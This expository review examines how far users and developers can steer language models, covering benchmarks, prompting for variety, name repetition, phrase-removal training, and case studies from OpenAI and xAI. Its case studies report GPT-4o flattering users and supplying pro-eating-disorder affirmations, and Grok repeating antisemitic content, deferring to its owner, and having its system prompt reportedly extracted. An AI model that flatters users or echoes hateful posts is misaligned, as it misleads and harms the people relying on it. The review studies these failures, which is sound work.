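| Before training, best of 128 attempts | 0.210 | 0.683 | 0.121 |
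| After training | 0.119 | 0.294 | 0.160 |

A model that returned every text unchanged would score 1 for miscalibration and have no side effects. The untrained model was close to that on average, and it copied the text in 13% of cases. Training stopped the copying and made the requested changes far more accurate, but did not reduce side effects. When the researchers rewarded the model only for avoiding side effects, the side-effect score fell to 0.025, but miscalibration rose to 1.463, which is worse than returning the text unchanged.

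Chang and colleagues also report that training narrowed the gap in side effects between common and unusual combinations from 0.114 to 0.005. They take this as a sign that the model had learned to control the two scales separately. But the gap narrowed mostly because side effects rose for the common combinations, from 0.216 to 0.322, while they fell only from 0.330 to 0.317 for the unusual ones. Only developers and people who can train an open-weight model can use this remedy.

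The scores probably make everyday use look worse than it is. The researchers spread the goals evenly across the scales, so a rare request such as "more formal but shorter" counted as much as a common one. A formula can also detect a shift in formality that no reader would notice. The models tested are now well behind the best available, but side effects did not improve from smaller to larger models, so there is little reason to expect that size alone has solved the problem.

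### What a model can produce and what a user can reach

The success of repeated attempts shows that a model's range is wider than what a user typically gets from it. Vafa, Bentley and colleagues (2025), in *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable*, express this as a sum of two gaps:

(ideal − obtained) = (ideal − best the model can produce) + (best the model can produce − obtained)

Suppose a user would give the ideal headline 10 points, the best headline the model can write 9, and the headline they end up with 5. One of the five missing points is lost because the model can't write the ideal headline, and a model with a wider range could recover only that point. The other four are lost because steering failed to get the model's best headline.

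The two gaps are usually difficult to measure separately because researchers don't know exactly what a user wants or whether the model could have written it. Vafa and colleagues got around this by using the model's own output as the target. They had a model rewrite a news headline in a particular style and tone, showed a participant both versions, and gave the participant five attempts to make the same model write the new version again. Since the model had already written it, any failure had to come from steering. Participants could use words from the original headline but not from the target, so that they couldn't simply dictate it.

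Sixty-two people used five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, to try to match 118 target headlines. Other people compared the results with the targets and said they would be very satisfied with the result only 17% of the time. A participant's last attempt was closer to the target than the first about half the time, as expected by chance.

The 17% comes from a strict test. "Very satisfied" was the top of a four-point scale, and few people have a precise headline in mind when they ask for one. The test also banned the target's words, whereas a real user who wanted "soars" would just type it. The lack of progress over five attempts is more worrying, though the ban may have contributed to that too.

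A larger experiment in the same paper, with image generators, suggests why practice helps so little. Vafa and colleagues had a language model reword each participant's first prompt without seeing the target picture. Given the same number of attempts, the model's blind rewording improved results 52% as much as people did. Much of the apparent learning was therefore luck from trying several prompts. The researchers did not repeat this check for headlines.

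### Broad wishes and exact instructions

*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether users lose control as their requests become more specific. Its benchmark, SteerEval, has three levels of specificity. For one personality trait, the broad goal is to express autonomy, the narrower goal is to express it through choices people make for themselves, and the exact goal is to include the word "self-authored".

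The researchers compared written instructions with activation steering, which strengthens a chosen quality by changing the model's internal numerical values as it writes. Users of a chat assistant can't apply activation steering because it requires access to the model's weights. GPT-4.1 mini scored each answer from 0 to 4 on how well it expressed the quality, how well it answered the question and how fluent it was. The table shows the combined scores for personality traits in Gemma 2 9B, a small open model from Google.

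| Method | Broad trait | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 0.58 | 1.01 | 0.06 |
| Written instruction | 2.99 | 3.21 | 3.17 |
| Written instruction with three examples | 3.10 | 3.27 | 3.47 |
| Activation steering, untrained (DiffMean) | 3.10 | 3.10 | 0.05 |
| Activation steering, trained (RePS) | 3.04 | 3.48 | 2.12 |

Control weakened at the most specific level, but mainly for activation steering. Written instructions worked about as well for an exact word as for a broad trait, and the two other small models gave broadly similar results. The clearest exception was Llama 3.1 8B without examples to follow, whose score for features of language dropped from 3.14 to 2.10 at the most specific level. So written instructions, which are what users give, mostly don't fit Xu and colleagues' general conclusion that control often degrades as goals become more specific.

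These tests set one goal at a time, and the exact goals they describe involve including a word. Keeping something out can be harder, as with the em dash. During 2025 many readers came to treat it as a sign of ChatGPT's writing, and users complained that ChatGPT kept using it after they told it to stop. In November 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced, without giving figures, that ChatGPT would now avoid the em dash if users asked for this in their custom instructions.

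The request "do not use this punctuation mark" is very specific and easy to check, so vague wording does not explain why the model failed to follow it reliably. If the announcement is correct, the same instruction became dependable only when the developer changed something. That change did not affect the default, so users who had never thought about dashes would still get them.

A small test in 2026 was more successful at reducing "not X, but Y". Boggia had the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus versions of Claude write 72 short texts in Italian. Half of the prompts included an extra line telling the model to write affirmatively and avoid the construction. The table gives the construction's frequency per 10,000 words.

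| Genre | Ordinary prompt | With the extra line | Reduction | Human writers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 39.6 | 10.9 | 72% | About 14 |
| Argumentative essays | 56.9 | 17.2 | 70% | About 12 |
| Promotional text | 32.3 | 16.8 | 48% | Not measured |

The reduction in promotional text could easily be due to chance, but the other two reductions are statistically significant. Boggia points out that the instruction brought the models back to roughly the human rate, which is true of their average but probably not of any one model. Sonnet and Opus stopped using the construction, while Haiku used it about half as often as before. If the three wrote similar amounts, Haiku still used it about 33 times per 10,000 words in oratory, more than twice the human rate. The user of a larger model could therefore stop it from using the construction, but the test does not show that anyone could reduce its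 use to the human rate.

Boggia also tried two methods that need no training. Picking the best of six drafts cut the construction by about two thirds, and asking for an affirmative rewrite of the draft removed it entirely. These results come from only two prompts in each genre. Boggia counted only the construction, so any side effects on the argument are unknown. A model asked only to edit a text can change its meaning.

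### Asking for more variety

Removing a phrase changes the wording of an answer, but many users would rather have a less predictable idea. The simplest approach is to say so. In their work on the sameness of models' answers, Schaeffer and colleagues tested five rewordings of "Write a metaphor about time" and of the same request for eleven other topics, using 15 models. The rewordings were:

- asking for a "creative" metaphor
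- asking for an original and memorable one that avoids clichés
- asking for inspiration from an unexpected domain
- telling the model that it is a poet known for startling imagery
- telling it to consider what most language models would write and then do something else

Each rewording made the answers more varied in most comparisons. For answers from a single model, the poet prompt raised one measure, effective rank, from 17.4 to 28.9. Effective rank estimates how many independent ways the answers differ. The poet prompt also produced the shortest answers, so greater length does not explain the increase.

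The researchers had a language model label the main idea of each answer to check whether the ideas had changed as well as the wording. Under the strongest rewordings, the most common idea's share of the labeled answers fell from 48% to about 35%. The effective number of ideas, meaning the number of equally common ideas that would give the same variety, rose only from 3.3 to about 4.0, which could easily be due to chance. Both results are less certain because the share of answers that the model could not label roughly doubled, from 20% to between 39% and 45%.

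Asking for originality seems to make the most common idea less dominant, but there is no good evidence that it gives users many more ideas to choose from. Schaeffer and colleagues also did not check whether the startling metaphors were any good.

Users can also ask for many answers in one reply. A model asked for a book title 50 separate times can return the same one every time, but when it writes a list, the earlier titles are part of the text it works from. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) collected 50 answers to each of many open-ended questions from 18 open models. They asked for one answer at a time, two at a time, or every answer the model could give.

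They scored each set of answers by its diversity coverage, which is the total quality score of the distinct answers divided by the highest possible total. If 25 of 50 answers are distinct and each of those scores 4 out of 10, coverage is (25 × 4) / (50 × 10), or 20%. The table shows the averages when they picked a model at random for each question.

| Request | Distinct answers out of 50 | Average quality | Diversity coverage |
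|---|---|---|---|
| One answer | 13.7 | 4.9 | 9.9% |
| Two answers | 18.3 | 4.5 | 13.2% |
| All the answers you can think of | 27.8 | 3.7 | 18.1% |

Asking for all the answers in one list doubled the number of distinct answers, but they were worse on average, and quality declined further down the list. On a second set of questions, listed answers were about a third as long as answers requested individually. A long list therefore works well for finding a title or plot idea, but poorly for getting a finished poem.

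Liu and colleagues also found that switching models can help. The best single model reached 23.8% coverage, but picking the best model for each question would have raised this to 33.0%. Users can't tell in advance which model that will be, and even a program the researchers trained to predict it reached only 26.3% coverage.

Verbalized sampling, which Zhang and colleagues proposed along with their account of typicality bias, adds probabilities to the request for a list. The user asks for five jokes about coffee, for example, with a probability for each, and then picks one at random, weighted by those probabilities. The aim is to have the model describe the range of answers it could give, whereas an ordinary request brings out only the most likely one. The method works in an ordinary chat window because the model writes the probabilities as part of its reply. They need not match the probabilities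 it computes for each token.

### Names across thousands of stories

Character names are a good test of all these approaches because a program can count them exactly. For *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) had 20 models write 44,782 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. Each story had to include five items, which the model received as pictures or as a list of words.

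They measured repetition with a Slop Ratio, the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories have the same name. If there are N characters and name i belongs to cᵢ of them, then

SR = Σᵢ cᵢ(cᵢ − 1) / ( N(N − 1) )

Suppose that of ten characters, four are called Elara, two are called Elias and the other four have unique names. The ratio of pairs sharing a name to all pairs is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9) = 14/90, or 15.6%. The user then bans Elara and Elias, and the next ten characters include three Hemlocks, two Fitzwilliams and five with unique names. The ratio falls to (3 × 2 + 2 × 1) / 90, or 8.9%, but all the repetition now comes from new names. To detect such a shift, the researchers measured repetition of names that were already common in a model's ordinary stories separately from repetition of other names.

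Without special instructions, the ratio averaged about 7%. The table shows how much each strategy changed it. It also shows how many names in the English stories appear in US records of real first names, a rough check on whether they sound natural.

| Strategy | Change in Slop Ratio (percentage points) | Real names in English stories |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 52% |
| Tell the model to avoid clichéd names | +1.1 | 46% |
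| Ban the model's 20 most common names | −5.1 | 20% |
| Write the story with placeholders, then ask for names | −4.3 | 39% |
| Have a reviewer program send back overused names | −6.0 | 38% |
| Use placeholders, then choose from five sets of names | −6.2 | 43% |
| Do the same, but reject names already used often | −6.7 | 44% |

Telling the models to avoid clichéd names, probably the first instruction a user would try, was the only one that did not help. Repetition got worse in 13 of the 20 models, though the average increase is small enough to be due to chance. Mozo Quesada and colleagues suggest that mentioning what to avoid may make it more likely. A model that interprets "clichéd" in its usual sense might also avoid John and Mary but still pick Elara. It also has no access to the thousands of other stories in which it has used that name.

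Banning specific names reduced repetition. In the 19 models that regularly named their characters, the average ratio fell from 7.3% to about 1.6%, and nearly all of that 1.6% came from new names. Mozo Quesada and colleagues compare the result to squeezing a balloon and describe the new names as concentrating "just as heavily" as the old ones, but their averages show a large improvement. New names did come close to the old level of repetition in some models. Gemma 3 27B, which had used the name Tiber 68 times, used Hemlock 44 times after the ban.

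The ban's side effects are a stronger objection. Once the models could not use their most common names, they began inventing names, and the share of real names fell from 52% to 20% in English and from 43% to 9% in German. Llama 3.3 70B, the one model left out of the 19, had given characters proper names in only 12% of its stories before the ban. The list of forbidden names apparently led it to treat naming as part of the task, and in about 200 stories it produced 78 characters called Zorvath and 73 called Zephyrine. Its Slop Ratio rose from 2.8% to 8.1%.

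The most effective method combines verbalized sampling with a record of earlier stories:

1. The model writes the story with a placeholder for each character.
2. It proposes five sets of names and gives each set a probability.
3. A program looks up how common each name is in the model's ordinary stories and in the current batch, and takes the higher figure.
4. The program picks the most probable set in which every name is below 2%. If no set qualifies, it takes the one with the lowest total.
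5. It puts the names into the story and updates its record.

This cut the average ratio from 7.3% to 0.4%, a 95% reduction. The first two steps and a random draw alone cut it by 89%, so most of the gain came from asking for several sets of names. The study didn't test having the model list five sets without probabilities, so it can't show whether the probabilities matter. The record helped remove persistent favourites. Elara soon stopped being Qwen 3.5 9B's most common name when the model used the record, but without one it stayed the most common throughout a run of 209 stories, at 9% to 12% of characters.

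The 95% figure somewhat overstates the reduction, because it counts Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne as different names. About 40% of the names this method produced included a surname, compared with 3% to 5% in ordinary stories. When the researchers counted only first names, the ratio was 1.0%, which puts the reduction closer to 86%. By that count, the reviewer program was almost as good, at 1.1%.

Readers' opinions are less clear than the counts. Three people, including the lead author, compared pairs of stories without knowing how the names had been chosen. When comparing stories that used the new names with ordinary ones, they preferred the new names as more natural in six pairs and the ordinary names in two, and they judged four pairs to be ties. That is too few pairs to prove much. A very low ratio may not be the right target, since novelists reuse common names too, and the strictest version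 of the method repeats names less than human fiction does. The study used open models and smaller commercial ones such as GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, so the largest models might respond differently to a plain request.

None of these strategies requires access to the model's weights, but the best one needs a program that keeps a record of earlier stories, and it uses 3.3 times as much text. That may be worthwhile for a company generating thousands of reading exercises, but someone writing one story can just choose the names themselves.

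Names are also unusually easy to change, because a program can replace one without touching the rest of the sentence, while removing a phrase like "voice barely above a whisper" means rewriting the line. Plots are even harder to change. When the researchers stopped supplying the five items for each story, the stories became more alike, and telling the models to avoid clichéd names made almost no difference to how alike they were.

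## Whether developers can reliably direct their models

Developers choose the training data and the reward signals, so they should be able to control a model far better than its users can. Users depend on that control. For example, ChatGPT began to reliably avoid em dashes on request only after OpenAI made a change. But developers don't always get the behaviour they intend, and OpenAI and xAI have published accounts of what went wrong in three cases.

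### Five abilities

Directing a model reliably takes several abilities, and a developer can have some without the others. Suppose a company wants its model to encourage people who are learning to program. It has to:

1. **Specify** the behaviour, which means defining encouragement precisely enough to exclude praise for code that doesn't work.
2. **Instil** it, so that the model really does encourage beginners.
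3. **Confine** it, so that the model doesn't also reassure a nurse who has miscalculated a dose.
4. **Notice** if the model starts praising bad code.
5. **Repair** the fault without making the model harsh or causing some other problem.

Developers and researchers acknowledge limits on these abilities. Anthropic publishes a long description of the character it wants its Claude models to have. In *Claude's Constitution*, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues write that they expect this description to be "unclear, underspecified, or even contradictory in certain cases", and that the training methods used to instil the character "remain imperfect and imprecise". They also find that training a narrow behaviour often has broad effects. For example, if Anthropic taught Claude always to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this did not help the person, Claude might learn a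 general habit of protecting itself.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is a July 2026 research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries. It describes "fundamental limitations" in specifying what an AI system should do, even when it serves one person with fixed preferences, because the system may pursue the literal goal at the expense of what the person meant. When people disagree about how a model should behave, no specification can satisfy all of them, though a procedure such as voting may produce one that most will accept.

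The 2026 International AI Safety Report is an expert assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In a passage that Computer Weekly quotes, it similarly describes models' behaviour as "often difficult to predict, even for developers", and warns that benchmark results alone can't reliably predict how useful or risky a model will be in the real world. The press release, AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), adds that many safeguards are improving but current techniques for managing risk "remain fallible".

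These statements come from people who know the methods well, but they don't show how often training fails or how badly. *Three ways to make Claude's constitution better* makes a related complaint, asking Anthropic for more information about the training that instils the constitution and more data on how the document changes Claude's behaviour. Much of the constitution is deliberately vague, so a great deal depends on that training. Developers' investigations of their own failures are more informative.

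### OpenAI's goblins

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces a cliché to a particular reward signal, which outsiders can't do for a commercial model. ChatGPT used to offer a personality called "Nerdy". In its system prompt, OpenAI asked for a playful, wise mentor passionate about knowledge. OpenAI also trained its models with a reward meant to encourage this style. The published prompt excerpts and OpenAI's account of the reward's purpose don't mention goblins.

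The first clear signs came in November 2025, after the launch of GPT-5.1. Users complained that the model was oddly overfamiliar, so OpenAI checked the model's answers for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had noticed a few mentions of goblins and gremlins asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%, but OpenAI did not find this especially alarming.

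The creatures became much more common with GPT-5.4, and OpenAI investigated again. Nerdy produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin". The average Nerdy response therefore contained about 78 times as many goblins as the average response in the rest of ChatGPT:

(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

OpenAI argued that if the models were just copying an internet fashion, the goblins would have been spread more evenly.

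The Nerdy prompt explained some of this, since it asked for playful language. To look for a cause in training, OpenAI compared answers to the same tasks with and without the words "goblin" or "gremlin". In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, the Nerdy reward tended to give higher scores to the answers with those words. Over many rounds of reinforcement learning, even a slight preference like this can lead a model to use a playful word habitually.

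OpenAI applied the reward only when the model had the Nerdy prompt, but as training went on, mentions of the creatures rose by nearly the same proportion with and without the prompt. For instance, if they tripled from 30 to 90 per 10,000 Nerdy answers, they might also have tripled from 1 to 3 per 10,000 ordinary ones. OpenAI concluded that the habit had transferred from Nerdy answers to ordinary ones. This is the most likely explanation, but the only evidence for it is that the two rates rose together, and some other change in training could have raised both. Training the same model without the Nerdy reward would have been a better test.

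The habit may also have passed from one model to the next. Developers often reuse answers from reinforcement learning as examples for fine-tuning, and OpenAI found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, along with an unusual number of mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI doesn't estimate how much this reuse contributed, but GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never launched with the Nerdy personality.

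OpenAI withdrew Nerdy in March 2026, which made GPT-5.4 mention goblins less often. It then removed the faulty reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. This came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before anyone found the cause. When employees tested that model in Codex, OpenAI's coding assistant, they noticed the goblins immediately, so OpenAI added an instruction to the prompt. The instruction, quoted in The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, forbids talk of goblins, pigeons and other creatures unless it is "absolutely and unambiguously relevant". OpenAI also published a command that lets Codex users remove the instruction.

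OpenAI had little trouble instilling a playful style, but its reward specified that style badly, and the results of training spread beyond the Nerdy personality. OpenAI noticed the creatures early but took about four months to connect them with the personality. The prompt in Codex was only a workaround. Removing the reward and filtering the data should do more, but OpenAI has given no figures for a model trained entirely after those changes, so it's unclear whether they worked.

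### The overly agreeable GPT-4o

Sycophancy is a more serious habit because it can change the advice people receive. On 24 and 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the update was meant to make the model's personality "more intuitive and effective". The updated model flattered users, reinforced their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a test in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger. ChatGPT supplied them, including "I celebrate the clean burn of hunger".

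According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy.

Changing the weight given to user approval can change which answer scores higher, even if the individual rewards stay the same. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.3 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 0.5 and 0.9. If approval counts for 20% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, 0.70 to 0.58. If it counts for 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, 0.66 to 0.60. OpenAI has not published the real weights.

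OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document about how its models should behave, already discouraged sycophancy. Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, told Fortune (2025) that it was concerning for the company to have released a model so clearly at odds with its own aims. But reinforcement learning trains a model towards whatever earns reward, and the reward signals had come to favour different behaviour from what the document described. Casper and Mindermann treat sycophancy as a failure of specification because a chatbot trained to say what users approve of can learn to pander to their opinions.

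OpenAI tested the update before release but missed the problem. Its automated evaluations looked good, but none of the ones it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. It also tried the update on a small number of users, who seemed to like it. This trial relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, so it was likely to miss any fault that the same kind of rating had encouraged in training. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because the users' response was positive. It later called this the wrong decision.

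OpenAI found and dealt with the problem quickly after the release. By Sunday 27 April, it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended. OpenAI changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version in ChatGPT, which then had 500 million weekly users. The restoration took about 24 hours.

Fortune reported that a hacker known as Pliny the Liberator claimed to have extracted the system prompts from before and after the rollback, and thought that differences between them could have caused the flattery. OpenAI mainly blamed training, but it also said that changing the prompt had reduced much of the harm. Training and the prompt may both have contributed.

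Restoring the old model removed the sycophancy that the update had added, but also the intended improvements. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its metrics were good. These changes should help OpenAI notice the same fault again, but a test for sycophancy would not have found the goblins. In 2026 Casper and Mindermann still listed preventing and measuring sycophancy as a research priority.

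### Grok's politics

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that replies to users in public on Musk's social network, X. Musk describes Grok as politically neutral and "maximally truth-seeking", but in 2025 he also complained that it was too "woke" and promised to fix it. xAI made many of the fixes by changing the system prompt, which is much faster and cheaper than new training.

Some attempts by developers to direct their models have worked almost immediately. Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) describes a user who asked Grok to name the greatest threat to Western civilisation. Grok's first answer was "misinformation and disinformation", and Musk promised to "fix that by morning". The new answer was "low fertility rates", a concern that Musk shares.

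Other changes had results xAI did not want. The table lists the main events from The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*, with details of 7 July from Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

| Date in 2025 | Change to Grok's instructions | What Grok then did |
|---|---|---|
| May | An employee added a warning about "white genocide" in South Africa without approval | Repeated such views in public until xAI disabled the change |
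| 6 July | xAI asked for "politically incorrect" answers | Linked the left with more violence since 2016, a question it had declined to answer in May |
| 7 July | An update brought back some retired instructions | Praised Hitler and posted antisemitic replies |
| 11 July | xAI told it not to trust the mainstream media blindly | Said there were two genders, having said three days earlier that there might be infinitely many |

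The update of 7 July was live for 16 hours. Employees at xAI saw bad replies on the morning of 8 July and began to investigate. They removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered, a method called ablation, and traced the behaviour to a few lines of instructions. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Others were instructions to match the tone of the post it was answering and to be engaging. According to xAI, these lines led Grok to repeat the hatred in other people's posts instead of refusing to join in.

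Accounts of the cause differ. xAI's statement says the retired instructions came back by accident, whereas The Decoder blames the deliberate request for politically incorrect answers. Musk first said that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts". A few days later, in a post quoted in Maginative's *Elon Musk's xAI apologizes for Grok's antisemitic rants that praised Hitler* (2025), he said he had spent several hours on the system prompt without success because of "too much garbage coming in at the foundation model level". These explanations are compatible, since pretraining could have supplied the extremist language, the instructions could have made Grok more willing to use it, and users' posts could have triggered it. But each cause needs a different fix, and removing a few lines of instructions addresses only one of the causes.

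The failure soon recurred in another form with the newly released Grok 4. When users asked for its surname, it searched the internet, found jokes about Grok having called itself "MechaHitler", and gave that as its name. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for what Musk or xAI had said and agreed with them. xAI added instructions telling Grok to rely on its own analysis and not to trust online sources about its identity (Willison, 2025). The company later added "even when asked" to the second instruction, which suggests that the first version had not been enough.

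The New York Times tested the political changes more systematically by asking Grok 41 questions from an opinion survey by NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago. It used xAI's earlier system prompts to recreate different versions of Grok. By 11 July more than half of the answers had moved to the right, especially on government and the economy. About a third had moved to the left, mostly on social issues such as abortion and discrimination, according to FlowingData's *Grok chatbot reflects political bias and Elon Musk's preferences* (2025). heise online's *Grok AI drifts conservative following Elon Musk's recent "corrections"* also reports a move to the left, while The Decoder reports only that these answers still leaned left. In either case, xAI had not moved all of Grok's answers in the same political direction.

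A version of Grok for businesses, which ran without these instructions, gave more neutral answers, like those of ChatGPT and Gemini. So xAI clearly could produce a political lean through instructions, but it was much less able to confine their effects. Instructions that favoured one side also do not fit well with its stated aim of neutrality. xAI found the faulty lines within days by removing instructions and checking how the answers changed. OpenAI took months to trace the goblins, because nobody can delete a reward from a model that has already learned from it.

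### How much the failures prove

These three cases can't show how often developers fail. Journalists and companies have good reason to write about failures like the Hitler and goblin cases, but hardly anyone publishes an account of a reward that worked as planned. Every release also involves many choices that users never notice because they cause no trouble.

Strong evidence shows that developers can change a model's default behaviour. Openly prejudiced answers have become much less common since the early models, though some models still have hidden associations. Casper and Mindermann report that leading models also make fewer false statements than before. Even the Grok case shows how much one company can change a widely used chatbot's political answers overnight.

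It is harder to change one thing without changing others. Developers train for many qualities at once during post-training, and they can test for only some of the possible side effects. More precise methods might avoid this problem, and researchers have tried them on both stock phrases and lack of variety, the two faults that make models' writing repetitive.

### Removing listed phrases

Paech and colleagues, who measured the overuse of words such as "shimmered", also built two tools to remove them. The simplest approach would be to forbid certain tokens, but if a model writes "catatonic" as "cat" followed by "atonic", forbidding "cat" also rules out other words that begin with that token. Banning 2,000 patterns this way made the text unusable.

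Their first tool, the Antislop Sampler, therefore waits until the model has written a whole banned phrase. It then returns to the phrase's first token, lowers that token's probability and draws again. The new probability is

p_new = p_old × 10^(−10s)

where s is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1. The sampler also excludes any token whose probability is less than a set fraction of the most probable one's. Suppose s is 0.2 and the fraction is 10%. If "Elara" has a probability of 60% and "Nadia" 10%, the ban reduces "Elara" to 0.6%. That is only 6% of Nadia's probability, so the sampler excludes it.

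The same ban still allows a word when there is no good alternative. In an essay about tapestries, the model might give "tapestry" a probability of 99% and the next most likely word, "mural", 0.05%. The ban reduces the probability of "tapestry" to 0.99%, but "mural" is still too unlikely to qualify, so the model still writes "tapestry".

At full strength, the sampler removed every listed pattern without lowering the quality score for short pieces of writing. It also removed every "not X, but Y" construction its search patterns could detect from a small Qwen model's output. But it is slow because it keeps backtracking. With 1,000 patterns on the list, a server could produce 69% less text in the same time. With 8,000, it could produce 96% less, so writing the same stories would take about 25 times as long.

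The second tool builds the change into the model's weights. Each time the sampler goes back, it produces a training example. After "Once upon a time, Princess", for instance, the rejected token might be "Elara" and the acceptable ones "Madelyne", "Nadia", "Freya" and "Isolde". For each acceptable token c and rejected token r, the method, called Final Token Preference Optimization or FTPO, reduces

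ln(1 + exp(m − (y_c − y_r)))

where y is a token's raw score and m is the lead that the acceptable token should have. Once it has that lead, training stops pushing the two apart. Further penalties keep the scores of all other tokens close to their original values. Ordinary DPO has no such cut-off and can keep pushing the scores apart.

The table compares the two methods on models from Google and Meta. GPT-5 scored the quality of short pieces of writing, and Claude Sonnet 4 scored long stories. Vocabulary variety is shown as a percentage of the original model's.

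| Model and training | Patterns on the list | Reduction in listed patterns | Writing quality | Long stories | Variety of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B, original | None | | 67.8 | 51.3 | 100% |
| With FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 47.5 | 101% |
| With FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 52.3 | 95% |
| With DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 36.6 | 91% |
| With DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 26.9 | 74% |
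| Llama 3.3 70B, original | None | | 64.3 | 36.8 | 100% |
| With FTPO | 1,000 | 66% | 63.2 | 35.6 | 100% |

FTPO removed more of the phrases than DPO and did much less damage. A developer with the right method can therefore remove thousands of specific habits at once. But training too aggressively damaged the writing. When the researchers raised the lead m from 2 to 16 in another test on Gemma, FTPO removed 98% of the listed patterns, but the writing score fell to 19.6. When they held the competing tokens' scores closer to their original values, the writing score rose to 69.7, but only 56% of the patterns disappeared. Llama was more easily damaged, so they trained only its final layer, which limited the reduction to 66%.

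An average reduction of 90% does not bring a model to the human rate either. Gemma used "heart hammered ribs" 1,192 times as often as people did, so after a 90% reduction it would still use the phrase about 119 times as often. The same reduction would bring a phrase it used five times as often as people did down to half the human rate. To match human writing, a developer would need a different reduction for each phrase and each genre.

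A bigger concern is that the model may simply develop new favourites. The reduction counts only phrases on the list, so it would be the same if the model replaced every "Princess Elara" with "Princess Nadia". When the prompt banned common names, for example, Gemma 3 27B overused Hemlock instead. FTPO makes such a swap less likely because it promotes several alternatives at once. The vocabulary scores are also encouraging, but they measure variety across the whole text, so one new favourite name would hardly affect them. The best check would be to make a new list of overused phrases after training and see whether it is shorter.

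The change carries over to new stories. FTPO worked on prompts that the researchers had not used in training and gave similar results on a separate writing test. The researchers leave other kinds of writing to future work. They also used open models, so the results don't show whether FTPO would work as well on the largest commercial ones.

### Keeping variety through post-training

Removing phrases does little to help a model that keeps telling the same story. Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026), in *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, attribute this repetition to fine-tuning. The examples are meant to teach the model how to answer a request, but they also teach it which subjects to choose. If most of the example stories are about kind young girls in cottages, the model learns to write clearly and also to write about girls in cottages.

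In the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families, larger base models wrote more varied stories than smaller ones, but after post-training the larger models' stories were less varied. The researchers think larger models match the narrow examples more closely. Asking for several stories in one conversation increased variety, but not to the level of the base models.

Their remedy, annotation-anchored training, separates the choice of subject from the writing:

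1. Before pretraining, another model adds short tags to each passage, such as its topic, location and the people in it. The new model learns to write the tags as well as the text.
2. In fine-tuning, each example has a request, tags and an answer, but the model learns only from its predictions of the answer. Its habits in choosing tags should therefore stay as they were after pretraining.
3. When a user asks for a story, the model first writes some tags, such as "LOCATION: Baghdad", and then a story to fit them. The user sees only the story.

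If x is the request, z the tags and y the answer, the model should learn the distribution

P(y | x) = ∫ R(z | x) Q(y | x, z) dz

where R is the choice of tags learned in pretraining and Q is the way of answering learned in fine-tuning.

The researchers trained small models with and without the tags and asked them for stories that began "Once upon a time". They measured variety by semantic entropy, which is 0 when every story matches on the features they checked, such as genre, location and the main character's name. The last column of the table is calculated from their scores.

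| Size of model (parameters) | Base model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Training with annotations | Share of the lost variety recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 8.24 | 6.86 | 7.87 | 73% |
| 1 billion | 8.47 | 6.64 | 7.67 | 56% |
| 2.5 billion | 8.56 | 6.88 | 8.30 | 85% |

The gain left general ability almost unchanged. On a set of reasoning and knowledge tests, the largest model averaged 62.3% with annotations and 62.4% without. So post-training does not have to reduce variety. Fine-tuning on varied human answers had already suggested this for surveys and short programs, and this experiment extends the finding to stories.

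Springer and colleagues also tested whether the method confines what fine-tuning teaches. They fine-tuned models on sets of about 200,000 simple stories, some limited to as few as 5 topics and others allowed up to 48. After ordinary fine-tuning, models trained on fewer topics wrote about fewer topics. This effect was much weaker in models trained with annotations, and it almost disappeared in them when the researchers limited the types of character instead. A developer could therefore train such a model on a narrow set of examples without making its writing equally narrow.

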